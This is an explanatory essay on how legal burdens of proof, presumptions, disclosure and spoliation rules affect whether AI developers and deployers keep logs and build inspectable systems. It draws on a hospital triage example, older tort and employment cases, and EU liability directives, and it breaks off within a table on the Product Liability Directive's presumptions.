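# How the burden of proof affects incentives to build inspectable AI systems

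## Burdens of proof and inspectable systems

The burden of proof is the legal rule that decides which party loses on a disputed fact when nobody proves it. In most civil lawsuits, the claimant, the person who sues over a harm, carries that burden. It can be hard to meet in lawsuits over artificial intelligence (AI), because usually only the developer (the organisation that builds an AI system and puts it on the market) or the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital or a bank) has the records of what the system did. Sometimes nobody made any records. Legal scholars have proposed moving part of the burden to the developer or the deployer.

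Such a move would help some injured people win compensation, and it might also change how firms build AI systems. A firm that loses whenever evidence is missing has a reason to make sure the evidence exists. It might therefore build more inspectable systems, meaning systems whose past behaviour an outsider can reconstruct and check from logs, documents and tests of the model. Or it might produce defensive documentation, which protects the firm in a dispute but gives readers little information. Hardly anyone has measured which response AI developers choose, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from existing legal rules, economic models, the experience of other fields, surveys and technical experiments.

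### The hospital case

Suppose a hospital buys a triage system from a developer. A woman arrives with chest pain, a nurse enters her age, pulse, blood pressure and symptoms, and the system rates her low risk. The nurse sends her home. She has a heart attack that night, survives with lasting damage, and sues.

What she has to prove depends on the kind of claim. Under fault liability, she must show that a defendant was careless. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, break this into three steps: identify the standard of care the defendant should have met, prove that the defendant fell short of it, and prove that the shortfall caused the damage. The hospital might have been careless by telling nurses to discharge patients on the score alone, or by leaving a software update uninstalled for months. The developer might have tested the system on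 too few women of her age.

In a product liability claim against the developer, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. She must prove that the system was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her damage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts that courts turned to this regime from the middle of the twentieth century because injured people had trouble proving manufacturers' negligence. Some forms of strict liability (liability that does not depend on carelessness) do not require proof of a defect either, and she would need to show only that a risk the defendant is responsible for had materialised. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, point out that the defendant's explanation of its decision is then irrelevant to liability. A developer that has to pay either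 way has no reason to explain anything in that lawsuit. It may have a reason later, if a deployer that pays under strict liability claims the money back from its suppliers, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect. Fault or defect then becomes relevant again.

| Fact | Fault claim against the hospital | Product claim against the developer | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Needed | Needed | The patient and her doctors |
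| Carelessness | Needed | Not needed | The hospital: staff instructions, training, update history |
| Defect | Not needed | Needed | The developer: test results, training data, design decisions, the model |
| Causation | From the carelessness to the injury | From the defect to the injury | Split between the hospital, the developer and the medical records |

Causation is difficult to prove. The patient must show that the low rating led the nurse to discharge her and that earlier treatment would have limited the damage. The hospital will probably answer that the nurse decided and the system only advised. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) found the same answer in disputes over home insurance, health insurance and Canadian visas. The paper also describes a complication that closely fits this case. If the patient sues only the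 hospital, the developer is not a party to the lawsuit, and the law gives non-parties stronger protection against demands for their evidence.

### What courts do with a missing fact

A court must treat an AI system as either defective or not defective. In the English case *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann said that a disputed fact takes the value 0 or 1, and that the burden of proof settles which if the tribunal remains in doubt. In the United States, plaintiffs by default bear the risk of failing to prove their claims, with some exceptions, according to a 2005 Supreme Court opinion excerpted in JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling* (2005).

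The phrase "burden of proof" covers two burdens. *Economics of Evidence and Proof* (Parker, 2007) defines the burden of production as the obligation to come forward with evidence on a particular fact. If the patient carries this burden and offers no evidence of how the triage system failed, she loses on that point, however likely a failure may be. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) describes the reverse case, in which a defendant with the burden loses unless someone introduces evidence that the event did not occur. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing when the court has heard all the evidence and still cannot decide, for instance because two competent experts disagree about the rating.

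The standard of proof is how sure the court must be before it accepts a fact. English civil courts use the balance of probabilities, which Lord Simon restated in 1974 as odds of at least 51 to 49, according to a speech published by the UK Supreme Court. On that standard, moving the burden of persuasion changes the outcome only in near-ties. If the judge puts the chance of a defect at 40%, the patient loses whether she must prove a defect or the developer must prove there was none, since the absence of a defect is 60% likely. If the court instead required 75% certainty, whoever carried the burden would lose whenever the chance of a defect was between 25% and 75%. The burden of production works differently, because a party that must produce evidence and has none can lose before the court weighs any probabilities.

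Courts and legislatures also have tools that don't move the whole burden. A rebuttable presumption is a fact that the court takes as true until the other side disproves it. If the patient shows that the triage system rated an obvious emergency as low risk, a court might presume that the system was defective, and the developer could then rebut this with its test results. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products contains such presumptions. An adverse inference is the conclusion that missing or withheld evidence would have hurt the party that should have produced it. If the developer deleted that evening's log after hearing of the heart attack, the court may infer that the log would have hurt the developer's case.

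Disclosure, which Americans call discovery, is a court-ordered handover of evidence to the other party. A current American case shows roughly what the patient could expect. Patients' families and others allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny cover for care. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the insurer to hand over documents on how the program works, what its developers wanted from it, whether they designed it to replace physicians, and how an internal AI review board oversaw it. The court refused access to the data, rules and source code, which it did not consider relevant to a claim for breach of contract. A claim that the program was defective would have given the families a better argument for seeing the code.

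The party that asks for evidence must first show that it is relevant, which can be hard to do without seeing it. Cen and colleagues call this a "Catch-22". They reviewed all 24 proceedings in which a party contested access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA for criminal trials, and found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21. These proceedings concern a single product, mostly in criminal courts, so they are a poor guide to how often an injured patient would fail to get evidence. Still, the result suggests that a right to ask for evidence is much less useful than already having it.

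### Logs, documents and explanations

People who want AI systems to be "inspectable" can mean quite different things by it, and in a lawsuit the differences matter.

A log is a record made automatically while the system runs. For the triage system, a good log would hold the exact inputs, the rating, the software version, the time, and whether the nurse opened or overrode the result. These records would help establish what happened. They could show that the nurse mistyped the blood pressure, which would suggest the hospital was at fault, or that she never saw the rating, which would defeat the claim that the rating caused the discharge. Doshi-Velez and colleagues stress that AI systems do not keep such records by default. A doctor can often reconstruct her reasons when somebody sues, but nobody can do this for a system whose designers chose not to store its inputs. Canadian immigration officers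 used a tool called Chinook that laid out applicants' details in spreadsheets, which the department deleted daily. Cen and colleagues report that the spreadsheets were gone when a refused applicant went to court.

Documents record how people built and tested the system, including the choice of training data, the known weaknesses, and the reasons for the alarm threshold. They can help prove carelessness or a defect. If an internal report warned that the system underrated heart attacks in women, the patient has most of what she needs to prove fault. But documents describe the system its makers intended, which may differ from the one they shipped. Cen and colleagues give the example of FST, a DNA program based on the same method as TrueAllele. An audit of its source code found that it dropped certain weakly informative stretches of DNA. Nobody could have seen this from the description of the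 method, and the omission turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

An explanation is an account of why the system gave a particular output. Doshi-Velez and colleagues hold that a legally useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. Answering these questions does not require interpretability, which is the degree to which people can understand a model's internal workings. For example, an expert can change only the patient's sex or age in the data, run the triage system again, and see whether the rating changes. More formally, suppose the system turns an input *x* into a prediction *ŷ*, and a simpler, readable rule turns *x* into *ỹ*. The rule is a faithful local explanation if *ỹ* equals *ŷ* at *x* and under small changes to *x*.

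Explaining a decision this way may be easy for a system with a handful of named inputs, but it still depends on choices the developer made long before the lawsuit. The expert needs the original input, which the developer must have logged, and the model as it stood that evening, which the developer may since have updated or retired. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also concede that litigants often learn only afterwards which factor matters. If the case depends on age and nobody recorded it, no one can work out which other variables stood in for it. A perfect explanation could establish that the system discounted chest pain in younger women, but deciding whether a careful developer would have caught this still requires the documents.

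### When the evidence is available and proof still fails

So far the obstacle has mostly been secrecy. Snoswell, Fraser and Simcock, in Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022), note that courts already have procedures for balancing commercial secrets against disclosure, and suspect that the opacity of the models will be the greater challenge. Fernández Llorca and colleagues use scenarios to test this idea. They ask what an expert could prove if the defendant cooperated and the expert received the technical documents, the training data and the logs.

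Fernández Llorca and colleagues attribute the claimant's difficulties to four features of machine-learning systems. Such systems learn statistical associations rather than causes, so they often do badly when conditions differ from those in the training data. They are also opaque, and even their creators, with access to the code and all the trained parameters, may be unable to follow how these combine into a decision. They are unpredictable where the training data was thin or the model fitted it too closely, and a tiny change in the input can then flip the output. Some also keep learning after release, but the authors give this feature less weight because they expect safety regulators to keep it out of products that could injure people.

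In the first scenario, a street-cleaning robot hits a baby stroller parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. The vision model may have mistaken the stroller for part of the background. Vandals may have put stickers on the banner to fool it, or someone may have jammed the sensors or broken into the robot's computers. If the vision model did fail, the reason might be a recent update that raised the confidence threshold to cut false alarms, a fix that the developer released late, or a fix that the operator never installed. An expert can check whether the stroller appears in the robot's list of detected objects, and intact raw sensor data would let her rule out jamming. That may be enough for a prima facie case against the defendant. But it only shows a correlation between a missed detection and a collision, and it does not rule out that the stroller's brake was off and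 it rolled into the robot. The defendant can also demonstrate that the robot stops correctly in slightly different light.

The second scenario is the most relevant to design. A delivery drone is landing when a child runs towards it, and it hits the child. If the drone keeps a list of moving obstacles, the expert checks whether the child is on it. If so, the expert moves on to the planned route and the rotor commands, and with enough data could reconstruct the whole accident. But if the developer built the drone around one end-to-end model that turns raw sensor readings directly into rotor commands, there is no list to check. A complete log of such a drone would hold the inputs and outputs and little in between that a human could read, so the choice of architecture limits what any later record can contain.

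In the third scenario, a school robot adapts to the autistic children it works with. It strikes a child, or another child becomes dependent on it. The expert must also show how much the adaptation changed the robot's behaviour after delivery, and a court may doubt that anyone could have foreseen the change.

These cases are invented, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues chose them to be hard. No insurance covers the victim, the victim has no contract with the supplier, and there is little human involvement that could account for the harm. The cases show that proof can fail even with full disclosure, but not how often it does. The triage system is easier in some ways, because its inputs are named variables and a nurse was involved between the rating and the discharge, but it would still have the same problem. Suppose the expert finds that a pulse two beats faster would have produced a high-risk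 rating. The patient will call that a defect, and the developer will say that the system works and her case was close to the threshold.

### From the rule to the record

The argument for using the burden of proof to shape design is that the rule changes what a firm expects to happen in court. That expectation changes what the firm records and builds, and therefore what outsiders can learn.

Some made-up numbers show why the first links are plausible. Take 100 lawsuits like the patient's, and suppose that a log would reveal a defect in 40 of them and clear the developer in the other 60. While the patient carries the burden, a developer without logs wins all 100, because no claimant can prove anything. A developer with logs loses 40. Now move the burden. The developer without logs loses all 100, and the one with logs still loses 40. Keeping the log used to cost the developer 40 cases and now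 saves it 60. (A developer whose logs would reveal a defect every time gains nothing from keeping them under either rule.)

The burden of proof may not change a firm's incentives if it never affects a verdict or settlement large enough to matter to the firm. A patient who does not know that software rated her will not sue over it. Cen and colleagues find that many AI cases stall or settle before trial, often over access to the evidence. Insurance can also weaken the incentive if the premium does not depend on what the firm records.

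The burden of proof may not create an incentive to build inspectable systems if it falls on a firm that doesn't design them. A hospital that carries the burden can train its nurses to write better notes, but it cannot add a log to software it bought. It has to get the developer to add one, by contract or by taking its business elsewhere, and a small hospital may lack that leverage.

Even a firm under pressure from the burden of proof may find a cheaper response than building an inspectable system. It can write defensive documentation, settle every claim quietly, or withdraw the product. If the court can draw no conclusion from missing records, the firm can also keep its records for less time.

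Finally, a firm may keep good records that outsiders can learn little from. In the copyright case that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines for searching its training data. Cen and colleagues recount that the newspaper's side had spent over 150 hours searching when a deletion wiped the programs and search results from one of the machines, and the parties blamed each other. The *Times* could afford to start again, but an injured patient would need an expert, computing power and money to use even an excellent log.

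## Older legal rules that turn missing evidence against its holder

Long before lawsuits over software, courts faced cases in which the defendant held all the evidence or nobody held any. They developed several rules that count missing evidence against the party that could have supplied it. The trigger may be control over whatever caused the damage, the loss of evidence that once existed, failure to keep a required record, or the opacity of a decision. A firm can prepare for a rule only by changing what triggers it, and keeping better records does not always do that.

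### Control over the cause

In 1944 the Supreme Court of California decided two cases about injured people who could not say what had gone wrong. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one broke in her hand. She did not know what the bottler had done wrong, and another restaurant employee had thrown away the pieces. The court let her rely on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident alone if such accidents rarely happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled the cause. Because the bottle had left the bottler's control before it broke, the court asked whether the bottler had control when the carelessness would have occurred, and whether anyone had damaged the bottle since.

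Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed and woke up with pain near his shoulder that developed into paralysis. He had been unconscious, so he could not know which of the doctors and nurses had injured him, or how. In *Ybarra v. Spangard*, the court held that everyone who had controlled his body or the instruments had to answer the inference of carelessness by explaining their conduct. At a second trial, the doctors and nurses testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury. The judge found against them anyway, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 1949.

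Four years after the first *Ybarra* decision, the same court went further in *Summers v. Tice*. Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man with the same kind of ammunition, and he could not prove whose shot had hit him. The court made each hunter prove that his own shot had not caused the injury. Porat and Stein (1997), in *Liability for Uncertainty*, read this as a case about evidence, because if only one hunter had fired, everyone would have known who was responsible. The chest-pain patient from the hospital case might want to use this rule when the hospital and the developer blame each other, but she would first have to show that both were careless, which she has trouble proving.

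*Res ipsa loquitur* is usually weaker than the hunters' rule. In most American states, the jury may infer negligence but does not have to. In California, the defendant must produce some evidence against that inference or lose on the point, but the claimant still carries the burden of persuasion.

A firm can prepare for such a claim by collecting proof of its precautions. The Coca-Cola bottler presented evidence of its inspections, but the jury still found for Escola. One of the judges, Roger Traynor, argued in a separate opinion that an injured person is in no position to refute this kind of evidence, and that this supported strict liability. The doctrine could therefore encourage defensive documentation, such as inspection schedules and test reports, which describe how a firm usually works and may contain nothing about the bottle that broke. *Ybarra* gives a better reason to record events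 as they happen, because a nurse with a reliable record of how the staff had positioned the patient, and who was with him when, might have cleared herself.

The other way to prepare is to give up control. A developer that sells its triage system as advice, and leaves the alarm threshold and updates to the hospital, can say that it controlled neither the discharge nor the settings. This would weaken a *res ipsa* claim even if the developer added no logging. The patient would have trouble using the doctrine anyway, because even a carefully built triage system will miss some heart attacks. The doctrine fits better when a robot drives into a parked stroller.

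### Lost or destroyed evidence

In the 1722 English case *Armory v. Delamirie*, a goldsmith kept the jewel from a ring that someone had brought to him. Nobody could value a missing jewel, so the judge told the jury to assume it was of the best quality. Lawyers call the loss or destruction of evidence spoliation, and courts still draw adverse inferences from it. Porat and Stein surveyed the doctrine in the 1990s and found it unsettled. Judges could usually choose whether to apply it, authorities disagreed on whether careless loss was enough, and it applied only to parties to the lawsuit.

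Since 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has largely governed how US federal courts treat lost electronic records. It allows sanctions only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve information it should have kept because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm. To presume that the information was unfavourable, instruct the jury to that effect, or decide the whole case against the party, the judge must find that the party *intended* to deprive the other side of the information, and gross carelessness is not enough.

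Rule 37(e) applies only to records that once existed, so it does not penalize a developer for never keeping logs. Suppose a patient has a heart attack and sues the developer of a triage system. A developer that deletes her log after hearing of the heart attack risks losing the case outright, and one that hands the log over loses if it reveals a defect. If the developer never logged anything, the rule does not apply, and the patient, who carries the burden of proof, has no case. The rule even makes logging slightly less attractive, because a firm with logs has to search them, suspend their deletion when a lawsuit is likely, and answer for any that are lost.

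A firm can also log everything and delete it on a schedule. If the developer erases its logs after thirty days and the patient's lawyer writes after six months, the duty to preserve them may have begun too late to help the patient. Courts have sometimes questioned such schedules. In *Lewy v. Remington Arms*, a family sued over a rifle that had gone off while their son was unloading it. Remington had a policy of destroying complaints and gun examination reports after three years. A federal appeals court held in 1988 that the trial judge should consider whether the policy was reasonable for documents of that kind, how often people had complained or sued, and whether Remington had adopted the policy in bad faith. For electronic records, the claimant would now have to satisfy Rule 37(e), which requires proof of intent for the most severe sanctions.

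Critics often complain that these rules mostly cover tampering connected to a current or imminent lawsuit, and they expect firms to tamper earlier (Sanchirico 2004, *Evidence Tampering*). Sanchirico counts preventing a document's creation as tampering, and notes that the law does not punish every form of tampering. He is less worried than the critics, partly because a firm that acts long before any dispute can hardly foresee which evidence would hurt it.

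That reply is good when a firm has to choose which memos to shred, but weaker when a developer is deciding whether to log at all, because the developer doesn't need to guess which entries would be damaging.

### Failure to keep records

A court gives a firm a reason to create evidence only if it holds missing evidence against the firm even when nothing was destroyed. An unpublished House of Lords decision of 1909, *Morrison v. Walton*, came close to this. As Porat and Stein recount it, a man had agreed to take a boat across the Atlantic with a crew but put no men on board. The boat sank at night, and nobody could say whether it had leaked slowly or been hit by a sudden wave. The court did not let him argue that there was no proof his breach had caused the loss, because he was the reason nobody had witnessed it. Some American courts have reasoned similarly about doctors who carelessly failed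 to keep medical records. In both situations, the defendant would have produced the evidence by meeting an existing duty.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, contain an explicit rule for missing data. Under the text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), employers should keep records that show how their tests and other selection methods affect applicants by sex, race and ethnic group, though a large employer may keep a sample. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, if an employer hires 60 of 200 men (30%) and 20 of 100 women (20%), the ratio is two-thirds, and the employer would have to justify its selection method, usually with a study showing that it predicts job performance.

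If the employer has kept no such data, the agencies may infer adverse impact from that failure, but only if the employer also underuses the group in that job compared with its share of the relevant labour market. An employer whose workforce roughly matches the market therefore risks little by keeping no data. An employer with few women in the job has a reason to count its applicants, because good figures would defeat the inference. If it expects bad figures, it has much less reason to count, since the inference would leave it no worse off than those figures would.

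The Guidelines also affect how detailed the records are. If the overall hiring process shows no adverse impact, the agencies do not usually expect the employer to examine each component. A company could then use an AI tool to screen CVs, correct the imbalance at the interview stage, and never study the tool. The Supreme Court limited the legal value of this strategy to employers in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), holding that a balanced final result does not defeat a claim by people whom one test had excluded. Even complete records under the Guidelines would consist mainly of totals and validation studies. A rejected applicant could learn from them that the tool favoured men, but probably not why it rejected her.

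The Guidelines may not last much longer. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on law, concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion does not have the force of law. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact, meaning unequal results from a method that looks neutral. But the Justice Department and the EEOC had already stopped using that theory in enforcement after a 2025 executive order, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Under the Guidelines, only the federal enforcement agencies can draw the inference from missing data, so it now has little practical force.

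The duty to keep records has so far remained in force. On 24 June, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork extended its approval of the record-keeping requirements until June 2029 (DirectEmployers 2026). According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC's agenda includes a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines from January 2027, and a separate proposal, still subject to public comment, to end the record-keeping duty. By October the EEOC had sent a rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

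Employers would still have a reason to keep evidence if both plans succeeded. Title VII itself requires an employer to prove that a selection method is job-related and consistent with business necessity once a claimant shows that it has a disparate impact. Ogletree Deakins therefore advises employers to keep their validation records and continue analysing their workforce data, but to do the analysis through lawyers under attorney-client privilege, which generally lets a client withhold such communications from the other side. If employers follow this advice, the burden of proof will lead them to produce analysis that helps them fix or defend a hiring tool but that rejected applicants may never see. One firm's advice is not evidence of how many employers do this, but it is a realistic example of how a burden of proof can produce more evidence without making anything more inspectable.

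### Opacity

The judgment that comes closest to penalising an opaque system concerned wages at Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer. Danfoss paid all workers in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for flexibility, training and seniority. Workers knew how much they received but not how the company had applied each criterion. In a sample of 157 workers, men earned on average 6.85% more than women. A woman who suspected discrimination could not compare her supplement with a man's because she did not know what either was for.

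In case 109/88 (1989), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. The court reasoned that to meet this burden, the employer would have to show how it had applied its pay criteria, and so make the system transparent. It also held that an employer need not specially justify rewarding seniority, but that if rewarding training puts women at a disadvantage, the employer must show that the training matters for the tasks in question.

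Danfoss could have avoided the burden by publishing a formula for the supplements or by scrapping individual supplements. Either step would have changed the system itself, without relying on someone having saved the right file. Applied to software, the same reasoning would favour a readable scoring rule over a complicated model whose outputs nobody can explain. A less welcome response would be to publish criteria that only loosely describe how managers, or a model, actually decide, which would leave a court to notice the difference.

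The burden shifted in *Danfoss* because the claimant showed a statistical difference between groups as well as an opaque pay system. A union can show such a difference in wages at a single company more easily than a patient can in the errors of a triage system. The judgment also depends on European equality law. By contrast, English law has long presumed that computers were working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

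The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to put into national law by June 2026, goes further than *Danfoss*. An employer that has not met its transparency duties under the directive must prove that it did not discriminate, unless the breach was clearly unintentional and minor. The worker no longer has to produce the statistics that *Danfoss* required first. The rule is now closer to one about missing records than one about opacity, and employers have a much clearer list of what they must produce.

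### A general claim for damaged evidence

Porat and Stein think these doctrines are parts of one idea. They propose that anyone who carelessly makes the evidence in a civil case worse should either pay compensation for this "evidential damage" or, where appropriate, carry the burden of persuasion in the main lawsuit. Destroying a document would be only one way to cause such damage. They count a loss of evidence as damage only if it deprives the claimant of an argument that might have won the case. If other evidence supports the same argument, losing the document causes no evidential damage, though it may make the lawsuit more expensive.

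A medical case shows how Porat and Stein value the loss. A patient has a 75% chance of recovery if doctors operate promptly. The doctors carelessly delay, his chance falls to 25%, and he does not recover. Of 100 such patients, 75 stay ill: 25 who would have stayed ill anyway and 50 whom the delay harmed. Nobody can tell which group this patient belongs to, and Porat and Stein blame the doctors for that uncertainty. The chance that the delay harmed him is 50/75, or about 67%, so he should receive 67% of his loss. Compensation for the increased risk alone would give him 50%.

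The efficiency argument is that people will take better care of evidence if they have to pay for the harm caused when it is missing. Better evidence lets courts apply the underlying law more accurately, which improves the incentive to avoid injuries. Porat and Stein add that nobody should spend more on preserving evidence than its loss would cost. Suppose that logging costs a developer $20,000 a year, and that missing logs reduce the value of injured patients' claims against hospitals by $30,000 a year. A developer that had to pay for this loss would start logging. Moving the burden of proof works only against a party to the lawsuit, so a claim for compensation has the advantage that it could reach a developer the patient had never sued over her injury.

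The incentive to keep logs is weaker when the developer is itself the defendant. In the earlier example of 100 lawsuits, logs would have revealed a defect in 40, so a developer with logs pays for 40 injuries. If a developer without logs pays each of the 100 patients 40% of her loss, it also pays the equivalent of 40 injuries, and it saves the cost of logging. Compensation at this level removes the liability advantage of having no logs, but it gives the developer no reason to keep them unless it expects them to show fewer defects than the court estimates. Shifting the whole burden of proof to the developer would give it a reason to keep logs.

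The main objection, which Porat and Stein take from the "process theory" of tort liability, is that a legal system may reasonably refuse compensation for one kind of loss while granting it for a very similar one, if the refusal saves enough in litigation costs. Porat and Stein reply that this argument has limited force. They also doubt that courts would face many new lawsuits, because a claim for evidential damage would always accompany a claim for some other harm.

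The objection seems stronger for AI than for delayed surgery. A court can estimate the surgery patient's loss because doctors know roughly how many people recover with and without a delay. To value a triage log that never existed, the court would need to know how often the system fails in similar cases. If the developer never measured that, the court cannot reliably calculate compensation, and the parties must also dispute what the missing log would have contained.

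### What the rules reward

| Trigger | What a firm can do beforehand | Does the rule reward creating evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the cause | Record its precautions, record events, or give up control | Sometimes |
| Lost or destroyed evidence | Preserve existing records once a lawsuit is foreseeable, or record less | No |
| Missing required records | Keep the records on the list | Yes, but only those records |
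| Opacity combined with a group difference | Explain the criteria or simplify the system | Yes, and it can reward a simpler design |
| Evidential damage (proposed) | Log when that costs less than the harm from missing logs | Yes for third parties; for defendants, mainly if the burden moves too |

The last column is a deduction from the rules. Legal texts are poor evidence of whether firms behave this way, because judgments come from disputes that somebody took to court. A manufacturer that improved its records after *Escola*, and then settled its claims or never faced any, would not appear in the law reports. Remington's three-year policy did appear, but one policy doesn't show how many other manufacturers had similar ones, or whether they adopted them to avoid keeping evidence or to save space.

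Even when a rule is long-standing, it is hard to tell what causes a firm's behaviour. An American employer may count its applicants by sex because it worries about the inference from missing data, or because of the record-keeping duty, private lawsuits or its reputation. Legal scholarship has not done much to separate these motives. Sanchirico observes that most work on evidence law concerns how well trials uncover past events, and little of it covers how the rules affect what people do before any trial. The judges in *Danfoss* did predict such an effect when they wrote that the employer would have to make its pay system transparent. To check that prediction, someone would have had to ask employees at Danish companies a few years later whether they could now explain their own pay.

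## Rules written for AI systems

Few of the older rules penalise a firm that never made a record. In 2018 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, set up an Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. In its November 2019 report, the group proposed a duty of "logging by design" to cover such firms. Producers would have to equip a technology to record how it operates if those records are typically essential for finding out whether one of its risks materialised. The duty would apply only where logging was proportionate, given its cost and feasibility, the size of the risk, and the effect on other people's rights, such as privacy.

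If the log was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the log would have helped to prove. Suppose the chest-pain patient needs to show that the triage system received her correct blood pressure and still rated her low risk. Without a log, the court would take this as true, and the other side would have to disprove it. The presumption would apply whether someone had deleted the log or the developer had never programmed the system to make one. If a deployer such as a hospital had to pay because of the presumption, the group would let it claim the money back from the producer that had left out the logging.

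The proposal did little about logs that don't help explain a system's behavior. The maker of the end-to-end delivery drone could have avoided the presumption by logging only sensor readings and rotor commands.

The EU never enacted the group's rule in this form. The Commission included parts of it in two drafts published together in September 2022, one on fault liability and one on defective products.

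### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was the draft on fault, so it would have covered careless deployers as well as developers. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, was also a draft at the time. It required documents and logs for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical triage, but gave injured people no right to see them. If a developer or deployer refused a request for this evidence, Article 3 of the directive would have let the injured person ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing. That person would have had to present enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the court would have limited the order to what was necessary and proportionate. The court could also have ordered a firm to preserve evidence. If the claimant had tried every proportionate way of getting the evidence from the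 defendant, the court could have ordered disclosure from a firm outside the lawsuit, which would have helped a patient who had sued only the hospital.

If a defendant disobeyed such an order, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. But the order could cover only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a firm that had never kept a log could not disobey by failing to produce one.

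Article 4 eased the proof of causation. In a fault case involving AI, the claimant has to connect the defendant's carelessness to the system's output, and the output to her injury. The court would presume the first connection if three conditions held:

1. The defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against this kind of damage. The claimant could prove the breach, or the court could presume it under Article 3.
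2. It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output gave rise to the damage.

For developers of high-risk systems, only breaches of certain duties in the AI Act could have triggered the presumption. Those duties concerned the quality of training data, transparency to users, human oversight, accuracy and security, and prompt correction of known problems. Failing to build in logging, which the Act also required, would not have been enough on its own.

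The Commission expected Article 4(4) to give firms a different reason to keep logs. Under it, the court would not apply the presumption to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission wrote that this possibility "can incentivise defendants to comply with their disclosure obligations" and with the AI Act's rules on transparency and record-keeping.

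Article 4(4) would probably have added only a little to the incentive to keep logs. Take 100 lawsuits in which the developer was careless and the other conditions hold. Suppose that logs would show that the carelessness caused the bad rating in 40 cases, show that it did not in another 40, and be inconclusive in the remaining 20. A developer without logs cannot rebut the presumption and loses all 100. A developer with logs loses 60 if the presumption stays in place, because it also loses the inconclusive cases, and 40 if the logs lead the court to lift the presumption. Most of the benefit of logging therefore comes from being able to rebut the presumption, which avoids 40 losses, while Article 4(4) avoids at most 20 more. A court might not lift the presumption in those 20 cases, since inconclusive logs hardly show that the claimant has enough evidence.

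The draft did give developers a reason to make some systems easier to understand. For a system that was not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove causation, and the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) listed opacity as a reason it might be. A developer could therefore gain by choosing a model that experts can explain, much as Danfoss could have gained by publishing a pay formula.

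The chest-pain patient probably could not have used any of these rules, because the nurse sent the patient home. The Commission left out cases in which a person considers a system's advice and then acts on it, reasoning that the harm is then no harder to trace than in a case without AI. The exclusion would also have let developers keep a human between the system and the patient instead of improving their records, even if that person had no time to question the rating.

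According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The proposal never became law, so no firm ever had to respond to it.

### Disclosure under the Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, software is a product whether it runs locally or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several provisions make this easier.

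Article 9 gives a claimant with a plausible case the right to relevant evidence at the defendant's disposal. As in the withdrawn draft, the court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must consider trade secrets and the interests of third parties. Defendants can also request evidence from claimants.

The court may also require a party to present its evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner", if the cost and effort are proportionate. Under the recitals, evidence includes documents the defendant must create by compiling or classifying what it already has. A developer with millions of log entries might therefore have to produce a readable table of one evening's ratings. This gives developers some reason to organise their logs in advance, when doing so is cheaper. The rule doesn't require them to explain a model they don't understand themselves.

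The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the patient sues the developer and the hospital holds the logs, Article 9 does not help her get them.

### The presumptions

Article 10 contains five routes to a rebuttable presumption.

| Provision | What has to be established | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
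| 10(2)(b) | The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against this kind of damage | Defect |
| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | Defect |
| 10(3) | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

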